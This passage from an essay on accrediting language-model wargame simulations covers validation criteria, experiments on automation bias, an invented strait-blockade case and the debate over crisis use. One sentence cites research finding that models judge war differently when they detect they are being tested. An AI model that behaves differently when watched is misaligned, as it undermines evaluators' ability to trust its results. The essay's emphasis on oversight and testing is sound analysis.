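| Escalation | None | The finding survives changes to deadlines, accident rules and Red's goals | The same, with every nuclear exchange traced | No forecasts of escalation or restraint |
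| Robustness | None binding | Five models, then a repeat on newer ones | Five models and reworded prompts give the same ranking | A frozen version that has passed drills on this type of question |
| Records | Version, intended use, criteria, results and decision, kept as federal records | An unclassified version for outsiders to test | The full log, open to cleared reviewers | An automatic log and a review after each use |
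| Sign-off | An accreditation authority approves a specific use | Someone outside the office proposing the change | The commander, after reading the open defeaters | Approval before the crisis, and a named officer who can set the tool aside |

Under these criteria, a simulation could never settle a choice by itself. It could change a ranking in doctrine or deliberate planning, but in a crisis it could only raise questions or add options.

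**Doctrine** usually takes months or years to write, so human teams have time to replay the game. They should do so because an error in doctrine can reach every unit that trains by it, and officers may keep applying it for decades. Doctrine also has to work against more than one adversary, so the teams should play against several. Repeating the simulation on newer models makes sense because the doctrine will probably outlast the models that supported it. The approving official should come from another office, to avoid the arrangement in Millennium Challenge, where Joint Forces Command both developed the concept and ran the exercise that assessed it.

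An adversary can read published doctrine and adapt. If a simulation shows that Red rarely attacks escorts that arrive late, and Blue announces that its escorts will arrive late, Red may start to prepare for them. The finding could then stop being true because Blue acted on it.

**Deliberate planning** concerns a particular adversary and a particular plan, so rival versions of Red, the simulated adversary, are more useful here than they are for doctrine. The requirement about rulings keeps the staff from ranking plans by noise. If Plan A scores 5 points higher than Plan B, but rerunning Plan A can change its score by 6, the staff cannot tell which plan is better. The commander signs because the commander must accept any remaining doubts.

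A live crisis leaves no time for new validation. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that states cannot beta-test a system during a crisis, and that the results may take years to appear and may be impossible to trace to one decision. They want evaluators to check the process instead, by dividing the work into small tasks that can be tested separately and having people combine the answers. They found little research to build on, identifying only 12 relevant papers among the 79,954 they screened, mostly by title and abstract.

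That approach suggests which questions a crisis tool could answer. It might list ways in which Red could physically interfere with a convoy, or point out assumptions in a draft plan that contradict each other. An officer can check either answer in minutes without knowing what Red's leaders want. Before the crisis, the staff could test the tool on 50 invented plans with known omissions and count how many it found and how many it reported that weren't there. The tool would not be allowed to answer "Will Red back down?", however well it had done in drills, or to forecast restraint, which a minister could take as permission to go further.

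The named officer should be able to set the tool aside without giving a reason, and the staff should rehearse working without it. Otherwise the officer may be unable to use that power in practice. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that much of the danger comes from people relying too much on machines, even when other evidence contradicts the machines.

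### How military personnel respond to machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Recent military experiments have found less automation bias than many people feared, though none tested a wargame.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education to the cadets. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public.

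Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials where the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. A military staff might accept one bad answer in twelve when identifying aircraft in a survey, but not when choosing a war plan.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This may overstate their aversion to the advice, because the study counts anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected it, which probably includes people who were right from the start. With five easier rounds per cadet and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 trials with advice. The 45 percent figure is based on 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, whether or not the cadet had anything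 to correct.

Cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they were told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The effect of what cadets heard about testing is the most useful result for a safety case, because it means an approval label can increase a tool's influence. That influence is appropriate if the testing covered the question at hand, but planners could place the same trust in a simulation approved for teaching.

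A larger experiment found more suspicion of machines. It gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author of the study, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that these personnel approved strikes more readily on a human analyst's recommendation than on the system's, especially if many civilians might die. Giving participants more detail eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

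A language model used in a simulation can produce pages of reasons for Red's behaviour, and those reasons may have little to do with what determined Red's moves. Adding this detail to a briefing could persuade a sceptical officer to trust the result without making it any more accurate.

In Australia, AI advice made no detectable difference to trainee officers' decisions. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees video clips and asked whether they would shoot the person approaching. In some clips, AI labels marked objects such as a rifle or a camera, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees apparently relied on what they saw for themselves. A planner reading about a simulated blockade has no footage to check the AI's advice against, so this result may not carry over.

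Another risk is that senior officers may trust an inaccurate simulation. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when people kept some control and when there was outside oversight, particularly international oversight. A planning simulation could easily meet the first two conditions even if its Red resembled no real adversary.

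### How to present a result

US intelligence agencies have faced a similar problem, because their readers also see a short judgement without the evidence behind it. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies, gives analysts seven terms for probability, each with a range. For example, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent and "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. To keep likelihood separate from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence, analysts may not state levels of both in the same sentence. The directive is still in force, and the US Intelligence Community says its director reapproved it in June 2023.

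The directive applies to intelligence products, so it would not automatically cover a planning staff's report on a wargame. Using its vocabulary without applying its standards would also do harm. If Red backs down in 62 percent of runs, an analyst might look up 62, find "likely" and write that Red is likely to back down. The analyst would then be presenting a count of simulated games as a judgement about a government. Confidence levels would not fully solve this problem, and a paper from the National Intelligence University (2024) argues that the agencies should refine or replace them.

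Other parts of the directive are more useful for simulations. Analysts must describe their sources and methods, separate information from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain changes from earlier judgements. Together with the experiments on machine advice, these requirements suggest five rules:

- **Print the intended use on the product**, next to the result, along with the uses it excludes. A reader who sees "approved" should also see what for.
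- **Give no bare probabilities.** If a figure is necessary, write "Red fired in 290 of 500 simulated games" and name the models and the scenario. Never write "58 percent chance that Red fires".
- **Show the dissenting runs.** Describe at least one game that went against the finding, and name any model, rival Red or reviewer that disagreed.
- **Keep the simulation's output separate from the staff's judgement**, in different sentences and preferably under different headings.
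- **Say what would change the finding**, such as a new minelayer or a different leader.

Reports need to describe runs that differ from the majority result because these often show the conditions under which a plan fails. Knowing that a plan failed whenever Red struck the port first is much more useful to a planner than knowing that it succeeded in 80 percent of runs.

### A worked case: the strait blockade

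In this invented case, Red closes a strait with mines and missile boats. Blue's doctrine is to start escorting merchant ships on the third day. A staff cites a simulation to support changing the doctrine so that Blue first spends ten days clearing mines and negotiating.

The staff ran each approach 100 times on each of five models, for 1,000 games in all. Blue lost at least one ship in 58 percent of games with immediate escort and 36 percent with delayed escort. Before the first run, the staff had decided that a gap of 15 percentage points would matter, and the actual gap was 22.

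The top claim is that this finding is reliable enough to support the change in doctrine. The table shows how each of the six premises of the master argument applies to this claim.

| Premise | Evidence | Main defeater | Enough for doctrine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and harm | A written statement covers finding gaps in one regional plan | Supporting doctrine is a new use, graded high | No, until the staff writes a new statement and gets it approved |
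| Adversary | The model achieved half of the possible agreement with human teams | A regional analyst forecast Red's behaviour better than the model did | No |
| Rulings | Officers rejudged all 640 rulings on attacks and rejected 38, spread evenly between the approaches | The officers trained at the same college | Yes, with the doubt recorded |
| Escalation | Red used force in the control scenarios, as specialists expected | Every game ended on day 30 | No |
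| Robustness | Four of the five models favoured delay | One model favoured immediate escort | No |
| Records | The log is complete | The supplier has withdrawn one model, so nobody can rerun its games | Yes, with the doubt recorded |

The evidence about the adversary comes from two tests. In matched games, the model agreed with human teams on 50 percent of moves, human teams agreed with each other on 70 percent, and chance would give 30 percent. The model's agreement above chance was therefore (50 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 0.5, of the human teams'. In sealed forecasts of 20 real events, the model's average squared error was 0.21, worse than the analyst's 0.16.

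The staff also had twelve human teams replay the blockade, six with each approach. Blue lost a ship in three of the six games with each approach. Twelve games could easily fail to show a 22-point gap, so this result doesn't refute the simulation, but it also isn't the human replication that doctrine requires.

The defeater about day 30 is easy to miss. Merchant ships were at risk for 28 days with immediate escort but only 20 with delayed escort, so Blue would have lost fewer ships with delay even if delay had no effect on Red. When the staff extended the delayed games to give both approaches 28 days of escort, losses with delay rose from 36 to 47 percent. The gap between the approaches shrank to 11 points, less than the staff had said would matter.

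The five models' original gaps were 31, 28, 27, 30 and −6 points. Treated as a small sample, they average 22 points, plus or minus about 20, so the true average for models like these could be as low as 2. The model with the −6 gap had Red use the ten days to move missile boats into position. That may be the most valuable result in the study, because a real Red could do the same.

The staff cannot fully answer another defeater. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports in its title that models' judgements about war can depend on whether they are being tested. The staff removed the word "exercise" from the prompt and saw almost no change, but the models may still have detected a test.

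The safety case therefore does not justify using the finding in doctrine. The staff can still use the finding to propose a larger set of games with human players to study the timing of escorts.

The same simulation meets the standard for finding gaps in the regional plan. In 37 of the delayed games, Red laid new mines in a lane that Blue had already cleared. The staff checked the plan and found that it assigned no ship to recheck cleared lanes. The Defense Intelligence Agency confirmed that Red had boats able to lay mines at night, and Blue's mine-warfare officers estimated that two such boats could close the lane before morning.

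Here the top claim is only that the plan has a weakness that a real Red could exploit. It would hold if Red had laid the new mines in one game instead of 37, because the supporting evidence comes from the plan, the intelligence and the officers. The poor forecasts, the fixed end date and the dissenting model don't affect it. The use is already in the written statement and has a medium grade. The staff could present it like this:

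The simulation results are approved for finding gaps in the strait plan, but not as evidence for doctrine, loss estimates or Red's intentions. In some games, but not most, a language model playing Red laid new mines in a cleared lane. Staff judge that the plan should assign a ship to recheck the lane, and their judgement is supported by intelligence on Red's boats and a review by mine-warfare officers. One reviewer disagrees and thinks Red would keep the lane open for its own tankers. A review is due if Red loses or replaces its minelaying boats, or if the plan changes.

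### What ends an approval

DoD requires verification and validation throughout a simulation's life but sets no expiry date for an accreditation. It would be sensible for accreditation to lapse after a fixed period, perhaps twelve months, unless someone renews it. Four events should suspend it sooner.

When the model version changes, the staff suspends any use that depends on the model's behaviour until it has compared the old and new versions from the same saved positions. In the blockade case, the staff would suspend the work on escort timing but keep the advice to recheck the lane, because people had confirmed that advice without the model.

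An adversary may change by gaining a new leader, a new weapon, or an alliance that alters what its leaders can risk. The staff should list such changes in advance and ask intelligence officers to watch for them, because a planning team may not hear about a reshuffle in a foreign defence ministry.

A failed forecast needs a definition, or people will excuse every miss. One surprise is not enough to count as failure, since events forecast at 10 percent probability should happen about one time in ten. A single miss on an important event should still trigger a review. If the simulation does worse than the regional analyst over 20 forecasts, any approval that relies on Red's decisions should end.

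An approval stops applying as soon as the simulation has a new use, even if the software has not changed. The blockade staff's approval would have lapsed when the staff used the simulation in a doctrine paper.

Suspending a simulation should also cover results already in circulation. The staff needs a list of every document that cites the simulation so that it can tell readers about the suspension. Someone other than the sponsor should have the power to suspend the simulation, since the sponsor has the most to lose.

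Sealed forecasts mostly test a simulation against a government's behavior in peacetime. In a crisis, leaders who fear losing power or being attacked may behave very differently. An approval that relies on those forecasts could therefore become invalid on the day the crisis begins, when the staff most wants to use the simulation.

### Banning crisis use or permitting it

One reason for a ban is that nobody can validate a new answer during a crisis, and a wrong one could help start a war. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) argues that existing AI systems are beginning to influence states' decisions on whether and when to fight. Time pressure makes mistakes harder to catch. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines aircraft with minutes of fuel left and an AI that highlights a single building, leaving the commander with one choice. Rautenbach warns that people's biases already tend towards aggression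 and that shorter deadlines will probably make them worse.

Supporters of a ban can also argue that limits on a tool's influence will fail in practice. A tool might be approved only to add options, but late at night in a crisis, its option may be the only one with a written plan. The named officer would then have to reject the only written plan in front of a minister, for a reason that may be hard to explain. Allies that rent the same model could also make the same mistake at the same time.

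The case for permitting crisis use is that staffs also make terrible mistakes without the tool. Human players in the Proud Prophet war game escalated to nuclear war by following their own doctrine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. A tired staff may overlook an option that a model would list in seconds. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, ask whether a commander would stake thousands of lives on a strategy that a model recommends and all training and experience condemn. A ban would rule out such advice in the rare cases where it was right.

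Payne argues that models could become a powerful tool for exploring crises once researchers know where the models reason like people and where they don't. This supports using models to prepare for a crisis more than it supports consulting them during one. A more immediate argument for allowing their use during a crisis is that officers will probably consult chatbots anyway, and an approved tool would at least leave a log.

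Careful people who favor limited use and those who favor a ban could agree that no current simulation should be used to predict whether a foreign leader will back down. They disagree about whether a staff under pressure can treat a model's answer as one more option to check rather than as the decision. If the staff can, a tool limited to checkable questions offers real benefits at a small risk. Otherwise, the limit won't work in practice and a ban is safer.

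The experiments with cadets and targeting systems don't show whether a staff in a crisis would reject a bad suggestion, because the participants weren't exhausted and had no minister waiting for an answer. A crisis exercise could test this by giving half the staffs the tool, with a plausible but disastrous option planted among its suggestions. Observers would record how many staffs adopted that option and whether the named officer stepped in. Until a staff has passed a test like this, those who want to use the tool in a real crisis should bear the burden of proof.
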